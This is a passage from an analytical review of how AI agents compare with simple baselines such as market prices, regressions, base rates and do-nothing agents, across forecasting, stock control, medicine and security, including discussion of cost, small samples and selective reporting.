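| Agent with search and the price | 0.075 |

Seeing the market price improved the forecasts of the model without search, but they were still less accurate than the price itself. The agent with search was more accurate than the price even without seeing it, though with only 76 questions, that result could easily be due to luck.

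The agent did worse against busier markets. On 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology in markets with at least 5,000 contracts traded, its Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. However, a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the agent, scored 0.106, which is 4% less error than the price alone.

This is possible because the two make different mistakes. If the agent gets weight $w$ and the price gets the rest, the average has a Brier score of

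$$BS_{\text{average}} = w\,BS_{\text{agent}} + (1-w)\,BS_{\text{price}} - w(1-w)\,D$$

where $D$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's forecast and the price. The last term is the reward for disagreement. Giving the agent a little weight helps whenever $D$ is larger than the amount by which the agent's Brier score is worse. Here that amount is 0.015, so the agent had to differ from the price by more than about 12 percentage points on a typical question. The weight that Alur and colleagues report implies a typical difference of about 21 points, and putting this into the formula gives the 0.106 that they found. An agent that stays close to the price can't pass this test unless it is also about as accurate as the price.

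The gain is less certain than it would be with 1,610 independent questions, because the questions come from only 322 markets, each at five different dates, and each market's outcome is counted five times. Alur and colleagues also estimated the weights from the same markets, but this should matter little because there are only two weights.

More recent tests give conflicting results on whether agents forecast as accurately as the market price. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved the search results for 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026, and later gave them to language models without the market prices. This removes the risk of leaked outcomes, but because the models didn't choose the searches, it tests how well they interpret evidence rather than how well they find it. On the 144 questions with known outcomes, the market's final Brier score was 0.176. Four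 models scored between 0.217 and 0.244, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.208. Averaging the models' forecasts with the price, even with most of the weight on the price, was less accurate than the price alone.

Most of the models' larger losses came from missing information. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. Traders presumably followed sales data that the searches didn't find. Misreading was a smaller problem. One question required more than 225 ships to pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models read that the canal could take at most 226, but three of them still put the chance at 43% to 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

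*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) found a better result for agents. It tested eight models on events that were still open on 1 July 2026, and let them do their own research with up to 100 tool calls per question. On 54 questions with a Polymarket price, six of the eight agents scored within 3 points of the price on the Brier Index, some above it and some below. Without research, all eight did worse than the price. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are stronger than most of those in ForecastGym, and the agents could follow up on what they found. ForecastGym also left out questions priced below 10% or above 90%, where it is easy to stay close to the market. With only 54 questions, an agent that scored level with the price could really be several points better or worse.

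Trading profits are good evidence that an agent forecasts better than the market price only after correcting for the number of traders who tried. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions a founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A trader who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that, but among a very large number of traders, one could plausibly do it by luck. The result needs the same correction as the 527 leaderboard entries, but nobody knows how many AI traders to correct for. In ForecastGym, where all the attempts are on record, no trading strategy made a significant profit.

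### Is a market price a simple baseline?

A prediction market price is simple to look up, but producing it takes work because traders read the news and build models. Some traders now use AI agents, so a price in 2026 may already reflect forecasts from language models.

Whether a prediction market's price is the right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. It is right for a ministry deciding whether to pay for an agent, because the ministry can get the price for free, however much work went into it. A researcher asking whether an agent can forecast at all should treat the price as an expert forecast. A narrow loss to it is weaker evidence against the agent than losing to a word-count regression was against the software-flaw models, because the agent may have done in a few minutes nearly what took hundreds of traders weeks.

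Market prices also vary in quality. The Bridgewater agent was more accurate than the price on ForecastBench's mix of platforms but less accurate on busy markets, so "beats the market" means little unless the evaluator says which market and how heavily it was traded. It also matters when the price was recorded, since ten days of news reduced the price's error by 9% in Dominus's data.

A simple statistical model can be nearly as accurate as a prediction market. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues that compared the two. The study's model for American football used only home advantage and the teams' win-loss records, and its model for films' box-office takings used the number of screens and the volume of web searches. The markets' typical error was 3% smaller for football and 6% smaller for films, or about 6% and 12%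 less squared error.

The essay disputes that these gains are small. It calculates that the football market's improvement over the model was half as large as the model's own improvement from using the teams' records. Football leagues also use salary caps and draft rules to keep games close, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had tested a version of this objection by looking only at games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. The market's typical error in those games was 13.0 points and the model's was 13.5, so the gap stayed small. Wars and elections may still be different. The essay estimates that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a strategy of giving every question the same probability by 0.13 on the Brier score, about three times the margin in football.

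### Questions without a market

In *Ben Stewart's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stewart points out that the great promise of AI forecasting is a good answer to any question someone might think of. Much of that promise disappears if an agent needs a human crowd's forecast first. Prediction markets cover a limited set of questions of general interest, and an aid organisation that wants to know whether a particular border crossing will close before June will probably not find a market on it.

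For questions without a market, the relevant evidence is how agents do when the evaluator withholds the market price. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without it, barely better than giving the same forecast every time. But without seeing the price, the Bridgewater agent did better than it on the small set, and the agents of Wang, Wang and Deng matched it. Good research therefore seems to replace much of the information in the price, at least for events that the press covers well. Questions without a market may get less coverage, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters at least as good as top humans on traditional questions, and thinks the main open problem is how quickly this success declines on other kinds, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election.

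The baseline for these questions has to come from somewhere else. The most common choice is the base rate. In the Polymarket test that Li and colleagues ran, the four Claude models beat it on the half of the 3,000 questions that resolved after June 2025. Of two small open models from 2024, the larger was indistinguishable from the base rate and the smaller was significantly worse. (Some of the Claude models have cutoffs later than June 2025, so they may have remembered a few outcomes. The model with the latest cutoff did no better than the others.)

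However, a single base rate for all questions is easy to beat. The base rate's score of 0.216 implies that about 32% of the questions resolved "yes", assuming that "no" was the more common answer. Polymarket often splits a number, such as a temperature or the price of bitcoin, into many ranges and runs a separate market on each. If there are ten ranges, only one can be right, so forecasting 10% for each would score better than forecasting 32%, even with no knowledge of the subject. The Claude models' gain may come partly from recognising this kind of question. Comparing the models with a separate base rate for each category and format would show how much of the gain remains.

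If the question is whether a border crossing will close in the next six months, an evaluator could count how many past six-month periods included a closure. If 3 of 20 did, the baseline is 15%. Because the rate depends on which past periods are counted, the evaluator should choose them before seeing the agent's answer. For a quantity recorded over time, such as a food price or the number of refugees, a forecast from its own trend and seasonal pattern is a better baseline. For whether an announced plan will go ahead on time, the baseline is the share of similar plans that did.

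These baselines are much weaker than a busy market, so beating them is weaker evidence of an agent's skill. To see how much weaker, the evaluator can run both the baselines and the agent on questions that do have a market price, without showing the agent that price. If the Brier scores are 0.20 for the base rate, 0.14 for the agent and 0.12 for the market price, the agent has closed three-quarters of the gap between the base rate and the market. The aid organisation could then expect a similar but probably somewhat worse result on its own questions. A few dozen of its past questions with known outcomes, all from after the model's training cutoff, would give a rough check.

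## What the agent adds beyond cheaper procedures

When an agent beats a regression or a market price, the improvement may come from the language model it runs on, the number of attempts it makes, or the searches and planning that make it an agent. An evaluator can separate these effects by running several procedures on the same cases and recording what each one costs.

| Procedure | What a lead over the row above suggests |
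|---|---|
| Constant answer | (starting point) |
| Statistical model | The recorded variables contain useful information |
| One call to the language model | General knowledge or the text adds something |
| Repeated calls, averaged or checked | Single answers contain avoidable noise |
| Full agent | Searches, tools or planning help |

A baseline that calls the model repeatedly should cost about as much to run as the agent. If the agent makes 30 calls per case and the baseline makes three, the agent may score higher only because it had more attempts.

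An ablation starts with the full agent and removes one component at a time. It can mislead when components overlap. If an agent has two search tools that return mostly the same pages, removing either one changes little, even though the agent would fail with neither.

### Cost beside accuracy

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that evaluations of agents must control for cost, because simply calling a model more often can raise its accuracy. They re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, alongside some simple procedures of their own. Retrying calls the model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests supplied with the problem. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random each time. Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The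 table shows results averaged over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4, warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4, retrying | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4), which writes notes on its failures | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4), which debugs its code step by step | 93.3% | $6.36 |
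| LATS (GPT-4), which explores alternative solutions | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming was as accurate as the best agent at about 40% of the cost. LATS cost 70 times as much as a single GPT-4 call and was no more accurate. Escalation was much less accurate than the best agents, but it beat a version of LDB that ran on GPT-3.5, which scored 80.2%, at less than half the cost.

The cheap procedures also set a standard for everything priced between them, because a user can choose between two of them at random. Using warming for 76% of the problems and escalation for the rest would cost $1.93 on average, the same as one GPT-4 call per problem. Its expected accuracy is

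$$0.76 \times 93.2\% + 0.24 \times 85.0\% = 91.2\%$$

which is better than the single call's 89.6%. An agent is worth its price only if it lies above such mixtures.

These are old models and easy problems, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that planning and debugging might help more on harder ones. In Xiong and Zhang's work on scanner alerts, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised far more of the false alarms inside an agent program than without one. Retrying also requires a test that detects wrong answers. No such test exists for a forecast or a patient's risk, so the program can only average the repeated answers or take a vote among them.

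The cost of setting a system up matters as well as the cost of running it. In a second experiment, on questions that require information from several Wikipedia pages, Kapoor and colleagues searched automatically for cheaper prompts. This cut the running cost with GPT-3.5 by 53% at similar accuracy, and the savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 questions. Regression takes this trade-off to an extreme, because collecting the data may be expensive but each prediction is almost free.

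### Agents that do nothing

For tasks that require actions rather than predictions, the equivalent of a constant answer is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested such an agent on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It returned empty replies and passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, so an agent can pass those tasks by doing nothing, even if it never reads the request.

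The evaluator should report results for possible and impossible tasks separately. Subtracting 38% from every score wouldn't be enough, because an agent that passes 35 out of 100 such tasks might have refused 35 impossible requests and completed no possible ones, or the reverse. Similarly, a security team needs to know both how many false alarms and how many real flaws a method dismisses.

The share of tasks that a do-nothing agent passes varies between tests. On τ-bench's retail tasks it passes only 5 of 115, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer test of everyday tasks delegated to agents, reports 0 passes on 397 tasks for an agent that sends one uninformative reply and then stops.

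Doing nothing can also be too weak a baseline. In the video games that *AutoPILOT* (2026) uses, an agent that never presses a button wins none of the tasks, but one that presses valid buttons at random wins 5.8% of them. For progress through each task, the random agent scores 0.258 on average and the idle agent 0.027. An agent that scored 0.25 would look impressive next to the idle agent, although it did no better than random play.

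### Many numeric columns

A single call to a language model often does worse than a statistical model when the input is a table of numbers, as the older models did on hospital records. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested five explanations for this. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled examples and asked it to label new rows in a single answer, without tools or code. They gave eight conventional classifiers the same data.

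The first check for memorised datasets withheld every example of one class. A method that learns only from the examples can't predict a class it has never seen, so it should mislabel every row of that class. Claude labelled those rows almost perfectly in two famous datasets, on iris flowers and breast cancer. Such checks left 11 of the 19 datasets for the main tests. On these, Claude's improvement over always guessing the most common class was about 42% as large as the best conventional method's.

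Four of the explanations failed:

- **The classes overlap too much.** When the researchers moved the classes apart until they no longer overlapped, the conventional methods succeeded, but Claude improved only slightly.
- **Claude can't follow a column through a long text.** When one column contained the correct answer, Claude found and copied it almost every time, even among 60 columns.
- **Long decimals are confusing.** Rounding every number to one decimal place made no difference.
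- **Claude has to label too many rows at once.** Asking for a half or a quarter as many labels per call didn't help.

The explanation that survived was the number of columns. The researchers replaced each table's columns with random weighted sums of the originals, and varied how many of these sums the methods received. Claude was the only one of the nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added. With about 16 or more, it did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class. They then took 20 artificial problems with only two variables and spread them over as many as 64 columns. The extra columns were just combinations of the original two, so the problem contained no more information than before, but Claude's accuracy still fell quickly. (The paper's total of 31 datasets seems to be these 20 and the 11 from the main tests.)

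The reason for this is unknown. With two columns, Claude's answers agreed 91% of the time with a rule that copies the label of the nearest example. With more columns, none of 252 conventional models agreed with Claude on more than 65% of rows. Comparing rows may become too much arithmetic to do without a program, though the study did not test this. With 200 examples and 30 columns, finding the nearest example takes 6,000 subtractions for every row. The rules Claude said it was following do little to explain this, since they failed to match the data in 14 of the 20 two-variable problems.

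The result mostly concerns one model, used in a deliberately restricted way. Garnelo also works for a company that develops prediction models for tables. Random sums of columns have no meaning, so the test prevents a language model from using background knowledge, as it could with a column called "blood pressure". That may be why newer models could still beat boosted trees on emergency patients, whose records had named measurements and written reports. An agent can also get around the problem by writing a program that fits a statistical model.

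### Agents that fit their own models

Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) gave agents this kind of task in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*. The data described financial contracts by 178 numeric features, with names and dates hidden, and the agents had to predict which contracts would do best over the next 20 trading days. The researchers wrote ten prompts, ranging from a strict recipe to "train a model which scores high", and ran each prompt five times with each of four Claude models. They scored each run by the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results.

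The strictest prompt required an equal-weight average, similar to Dawes's, so the agent chose only the features. The table compares the median score on that prompt with the median on the three least restrictive prompts.

| Model | Equal-weight average | Free choice of method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.115 | 0.116 |
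| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.105 | 0.108 |

Four of the 20 equal-weight runs had identical scores because they all ranked the features by past correlation with the target, kept about twenty, reversed the sign of those with negative correlations and averaged them. A short script could do this without a language model, so it would make a good simple baseline. Lifting the equal-weight restriction added about 0.025 to Fable's median score and 0.016 to Opus's, and almost nothing to the other two models'.

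On 7 of the 10 prompts, the choice of model explained less than half of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation between runs of the same model. On the equal-weight prompt it explained 18%, which is about what chance would produce. If 20 equally good runs were split at random into four groups of five, the grouping would explain 3/19 of the variation, or 16%, on average. A comparison based on one run per model could easily have ranked the models in the wrong order.

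The choice of model mattered more in a second experiment, where agents also had to submit predictions over four rounds and stake virtual money on them. Opus 5.5 agents returned 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 agents 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol agents 2.2%. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never staked anything, but weaker predictions explained most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap with Opus 5.5. No agent beat the platform's benchmark model, which returned 28.2%.

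Bencsik and colleagues run the platform, and its research team built that benchmark, so the agents lost to specialists who knew the data well rather than to a simple baseline. Opus agents did better with a simple method, returning 22.7% when told to use equal weights and 17.6% when told to use boosted trees. But 69% of the gap in the underlying scores came from a bonus for originality, which the trees mostly missed because they resembled the benchmark.

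Spending more didn't buy higher returns. The number of tokens (units of text) that an agent processed had no clear relation to its return, and Fable agents cost about ten times as much as Opus agents without doing measurably better. Running more copies of one agent also adds less than it seems to. If the results of $n$ agents have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

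$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. In the experiment with the most freedom, the correlation between Opus agents was 0.81, so eight of them were worth about 1.2.

The agents' own reports of their accuracy were often wrong. In 39 of the 162 runs in the first experiment, the agent reported a correlation more than 0.2 above what it achieved, a large error given that the real correlations were around 0.1. The usual cause was leakage from testing on randomly chosen days, since the 20-day outcomes of neighbouring days mostly overlap. Of the 28 runs tested this way, the agent overstated its accuracy by more than 0.2 in 26. When agents tested on a later period instead, their reports were usually about right.

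### A classical rule, a language model and both

Stock control has had good formulas for decades, so it is a useful place to test whether an agent adds anything to them. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of a classical ordering rule and a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of them based on real clothing sales. The rule estimates demand from past sales, sets a target stock level, and orders the difference between the target and the stock already held or on its way, up to a cap. In one combination, the model saw the rule's recommendation and made the final decision. In the other, the model estimated demand and delivery times, and the rule calculated the order. The scores are profit as a share of the best conceivable profit.

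| Method | All problems | Fixed delivery time | Random delivery time, some orders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Rule advises, model decides | 0.538 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Model estimates, rule decides | 0.501 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

(The fixed-delivery column combines the paper's separate averages. Its text gives 0.218 for the last cell, but its overall averages imply 0.24.)

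Both combinations beat the rule and the model alone, though the second only just beat the model. The rule was slightly better than the model when deliveries were predictable, and the model's overall lead came entirely from problems where a quarter of the orders never arrived. In one of these, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. The model identified several shipments as long overdue, counted only 390 units as available, and ordered 210 more.

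This advantage reflects the rule's weakness as much as the model's ability. Orders that arrived did so within three periods, so a rule that stopped counting orders more than three periods old would have avoided the same mistake. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that one could extend the rule with statistical methods for detecting changes in demand, but they chose to use the language model for this instead. The study therefore shows that a language model can correct a rule in a situation the rule wasn't designed for, but it doesn't show that the correction requires one.

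The rule was better at weighing the cost of running out against the cost of storage. When a lost sale went from costing the same as storing an item to costing 19 times as much, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the rule, but only from 74% to 76% with the model alone. The model also mistook random noise for trends, and once treated a single week of high demand as a lasting change. However, it could use information the rule didn't, such as the fact that swimwear sells in summer.

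The benefit of the combination depends on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, giving it the rule's advice raised the score only from 0.460 to 0.461, apparently because the model tended not to use it. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) tested the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 on 60 of the problems and reported scores of 0.560 with the advice and 0.559 without. A stronger model may already do most of what the rule does, though 60 problems are too few to rule out a modest gain.

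Improving the rule might help more than improving the model. *SabreAgent* (2026) uses a language model only to design an ordering policy in advance, and the policy then runs without it. It scored 0.631 on all 1,320 problems, compared with 0.538 for the best of Baek and colleagues' methods. In *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of 20 vending sites over 180 days, four of five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based stock-control method.

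### Letting the data choose

Similar designs exist in medicine, where a language model supplies ideas or reads text and a statistical procedure weighs the information. Dawes would have expected this division of work to suit experts. It is quite different from multi-agent systems in which the agents discuss a patient and then output a probability.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that writes bedside checklists. A language model (GPT-5 in the main tests) proposes yes-or-no rules, such as whether a patient's lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its five-year best. The model has no access to individual patients' data. A program tests each rule on past patients and discards those that predict poorly or duplicate another rule. The language model then suggests combinations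 of up to six rules, and the program keeps the one that predicts best. Each rule that applies to a patient adds one point to their score.

Across eight hospital prediction tasks, the checklists had an average ROC area of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression and 0.73 for a small decision tree. When a language model wrote the checklist without any testing on data, the average was 0.59, so most of the improvement over chance depended on the data. A better comparison for judging the language model's contribution is Optimal Checklists, which selects from a fixed list of simple thresholds without a language model and averaged 0.62. The language model's proposed rules probably helped, but the two methods also search for combinations differently, which may explain part of the difference.

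The checklists are no more accurate than a regression, so the case for them is that a nurse can remember and apply them. In a survey that told 18 clinicians to assume AgentScore's checklists and a rival method's were equally accurate, 67% preferred AgentScore's overall and 6% preferred the rival's. The accuracy comparison is less fair to the rival methods, because the researchers restricted them to weights of −1, 0 and +1 to make their scores as simple as AgentScore's, and some of them normally use larger whole numbers.

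A language model can also turn text into inputs for a regression. *Paging Dr. GPT* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to read the discharge summaries of 14,011 heart patients who left hospital alive and rate each patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health from 1 to 100. A logistic regression then predicted the outcome from these ratings, 70 items in the patient's structured record, or both.

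| Outcome | Record only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0.829 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.843 | 0.864 | 0.884 |
| Readmission within 90 days | 0.666 | 0.711 | 0.720 |

The incremental value of reading the notes is the last column minus the first, which is 0.057 for death within a year. The tenth of patients the regression ranked at highest risk had a one-year death rate of 55% when it used both sources, compared with 43% when it used the record alone. With about 4,200 test patients, using both sources put roughly 50 more of the patients who died on the high-risk list.

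The regression also uses past outcomes to estimate how much risk each rating indicates. When GPT-4o mini rated the risk of death, it gave over 99% of patients one of only eight numbers, and a rating of 70 did not mean a 70% chance of dying.

The study shows that the notes contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a language model is needed to extract it. When Anderson and colleagues read the notes of patients whose predicted risk had risen most, they found discussions of palliative care and stopping treatment. A regression on word counts could also pick up "palliative" and "hospice", but the study didn't include one. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the 0.057 depends on the language model.

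### When the answer is a fitted model

An agent that can write code often answers a prediction task by fitting a standard model. When Bencsik and colleagues let agents choose the model type, 99 of 100 runs on five of the prompts used boosted trees. The resulting score measures both the quality of the fitted trees and the agent's skill in building them.

Evaluators should compare the trees with the usual baselines on new cases. To measure the agent's skill, they should compare it with a program that automatically tunes the same kind of model on the same data, with the same computing budget. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific prediction problems, includes a reproduction of each published method and a baseline that only tunes settings. A separate agent scores the results on data that the first agent never sees, which guards against inflated reports like those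 in the financial study. If automatic tuning does as well as the agent, the agent may still have saved an analyst some work, but it has shown no better judgement about the problem. If the agent does better, the evaluator can fit a plain regression using the agent's features to see whether they account for the lead.

To make a fair claim, researchers also need to state what runs when someone makes a decision. AgentScore's finished checklist uses no language model, so its accuracy is evidence that a language model can help design a good checklist, not that one can judge a patient's risk. Anderson and colleagues' regression needs the language model for every new patient, so changing the model could change its predictions. For the financial study, a fair claim would be that Claude Opus 5.5, given 178 prepared features, typically builds a model that predicts slightly better than an equal-weight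 average but earns less than the one built by the platform's own researchers.

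## How often published claims survive

There is no single figure for how many claims about agents survive a comparison with a simple baseline. Many papers don't include such a comparison, and researchers tend not to publish comparisons in which their own system did worse. "Survive" can also mean either that the agent scores higher than the baseline, that it scores higher by more than chance would explain, or that it is better by enough to justify its cost.

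ForecastBench shows how much the answer depends on what counts as surviving, because it keeps the results of weak entries as well as strong ones. About a quarter of the entries on its August 2026 leaderboard scored higher than a forecaster who copied the market price in the prompt, but no AI system significantly beat the newer market price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cost can also change the answer. Dixit and colleagues' fine-tuned model was significantly better than a regression at labelling severity, but a team might decide that so small a gain doesn't justify running a language model.

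### Four verdicts

Most comparisons fit one of four verdicts. An agent is *significantly better* if it beats the strongest simple baseline in the study and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. It is *worse* if the baseline beats it by the same standard. The two are *not distinguishable* if the interval includes zero, either because they are about equally good or because the test was too small to show a difference. The claim is *not tested* if nobody ran a simple baseline on the same cases, even if the agent beat people or other language models.

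Small tests often lead to claims that are stronger than the results support. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compares an agent with fixed rules on six invented security alerts. The agent caught every real threat and the rules caught 75%, so the survey concludes that such agents can reduce missed detections. With only six alerts, 75% must mean three of four real threats, so the agent caught just one more than the rules did.

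*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) asked four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to separate true security alerts from false ones, and reports strong results. In one of its two test sets, 30 of the 35 alerts were false, so always answering "false alarm" would be right 86% of the time. The study compared the models only with one another on this task, so its claim has not been tested against this simple baseline.

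*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that Bandit, a free scanner for Python code, was faster and more effective than agents built on general-purpose open-source models, which often gave fabricated locations for flaws. Stronger models might do better, as they did against other scanners in VEX-BENCH.

Some results are mixed. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed every alert from a conventional attack detector and closed the ones it judged harmless. False alarms fell by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to around 3. But the model also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detector had caught, which cut the share of attacks that reached an analyst from 53% to between 30% and 37%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many false alarms a team would accept to avoid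 missing one attack. A stricter cut-off on the detector's own risk score would also reduce false alarms and miss more attacks, but without a language model, so it is the natural baseline.

Comparisons with baselines can also mislead when the methods receive different inputs. *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.86 for a diagnostic chatbot and 0.88 for three simple text classifiers, including logistic regression. The classifiers received clean lists of symptoms, while the chatbot had to extract the symptoms from conversation. Running the classifiers on the patients' own words would show which method works better with real patients.

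A tie can also mean that no method could do better with the same data. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* tries to estimate the best accuracy that any method could reach with a given set of variables. For predicting readmission after about 99,000 hospital stays, it estimates a ceiling of 62.25%, averaging the accuracy on patients who returned and on those who didn't. The best model reached 62.23%. If that estimate is right, no agent using the same variables could do noticeably better. But the estimate comes from a fitted model's own probabilities, and a calibrated model's probabilities always imply the accuracy it achieves. The close match may therefore show only that the model was well calibrated, and the paper treats its estimate as a lower bound on the true ceiling.

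### How many papers run a simple baseline?

Machine-learning researchers often left out simple baselines before language-model agents existed. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed 121 papers on new prediction methods from a leading machine-learning conference in 2017. Of these, 91% reported no uninformed baseline, such as guessing, and only 3% formally tested whether the new method was better than competing methods.

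Papers on security agents include baseline comparisons somewhat more often. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* covers 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026. Of these, 36 compared the agent with tools that use no AI, and 27 compared it with earlier machine learning. Three papers did both, so 60 made at least one comparison and 40 made neither.

Even 60 is probably too high a count of papers with a simple baseline, because "earlier machine learning" includes deep neural networks, and some of the non-AI tools are elaborate programs. The survey also counts papers that made a comparison regardless of the result. Only 18 of the papers checked whether repeated runs gave consistent results, so in many of the others a reported lead could come from one lucky run.

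*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* reviews 23 studies, 18 of which name a baseline, though the review also counts human experts and deep learning as baselines. It describes results against EPSS as "competitive but not decisive", and it takes its figures from the studies without re-running them. Few of the studies report calibration. Only 7 made code, data or prompts public, which limits how many an outsider could check by adding a missing baseline.

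### What happens when someone adds one

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* is the broadest attempt to add missing baselines, though it covers deep learning in the sciences rather than agents. The researchers took 36 prediction tasks from papers published in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals between January 2024 and September 2026. For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and wrote a script to predict test cases whose answers it couldn't see. The script could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use pretrained models. The researchers repeated this five times per task and took the median score.

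The baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks, or 33%. If the tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 20% to 50%. These counts come from comparing scores without significance tests, so some of the 12 and some of the other 24 may belong under "not distinguishable".

Some features of the design may have made the baselines look stronger. Claude was asked for a reasonable model, not necessarily a simple one, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. For most tasks, Claude also had a target, because the documentation gave the published method's score. The average share of the gap that the baselines closed falls from 85.7% to 79.6% if the 23 attempts that produced no score are counted as zero. The choice of papers may have made the baselines look weaker, because all 36 papers had public data, and teams that share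 their data may be more careful than most.

A test on nine tasks suggests that Claude did not succeed by copying ideas from the papers. The median share of the gap closed fell from 88% to 83% without the paper's text, a difference that could be chance, and to 17% without the training data.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, rough network with a slow, very precise solver, which would have run faster if set to the network's level of precision. Others chose an inefficient solver.

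McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with a stronger solver, which outperformed the neural network in seven. One network went from 24 times faster than the original solver to ten times slower than the stronger one. Another still beat the stronger solver, but its advantage fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on relatively easy problems, so seven in ten isn't a failure rate for the field. McGreivy and Hakim also decided which baselines counted as weak. The fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains than the unfair ones.

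### How weak baselines and selective reporting combine

Weak baselines make some losing methods appear to win, and selective reporting then hides many of the remaining losses. McGreivy and Hakim found evidence of selective reporting by comparing two groups of papers. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat standard solvers, 80% mentioned the advantage in the abstract. Of 60 papers on a type of network that researchers in the field know to be slower than standard solvers, only 8% mentioned speed relative to a solver in the abstract, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere.

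Suppose 100 teams each build an agent. Twenty of the agents can beat a strong baseline, another 40 can beat only a weak one, and 40 can beat neither. If a share $p$ of the agents beat the baseline that their team chose, and teams report a share $a$ of their wins and $b$ of their losses, then the share of reported results that are wins is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

With strong baselines and full reporting, readers would see a success rate of 20%. Weak baselines alone raise it to 60%. If teams report 80% of wins and 8% of losses, as in the abstracts above, strong baselines give 71% and weak ones give 94%. In that last case readers see 48 wins and about three losses. (In McGreivy and Hakim's random sample of abstracts that reported experimental results, 220 of 232, or 95%, mentioned only positive ones.)

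Only 16 of those 48 wins, or a third, would survive a strong baseline. Publishing all the losses wouldn't change that share, because it wouldn't affect how any of the wins compare with a strong baseline. Using stronger baselines would rule out the other 32 wins, but the missing losses would still be unpublished.

Nobody has measured reporting rates for papers on agents, and some authors publish losses. Alpay and Alpay state in their abstract that a more expensive ranking step made their method worse, although the drop was probably only two or three flaws. The bias can also favour the baseline. Empirical Security maintains EPSS, and Bigan, Dufour and Garnelo work for companies that develop conventional prediction models. Such companies have little reason to publish comparisons in which a language model did better.

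### Twenty-seven comparisons

The table applies the four verdicts to comparisons from vulnerability triage, medicine and forecasting. Where a study reported no significance test, the verdict is an estimate based on the size of the gap and the number of cases. "Narrowly" marks borderline estimates.

| Study and task | Model or system | Simple baseline | Test cases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
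| *Vulnerability triage* | | | | |
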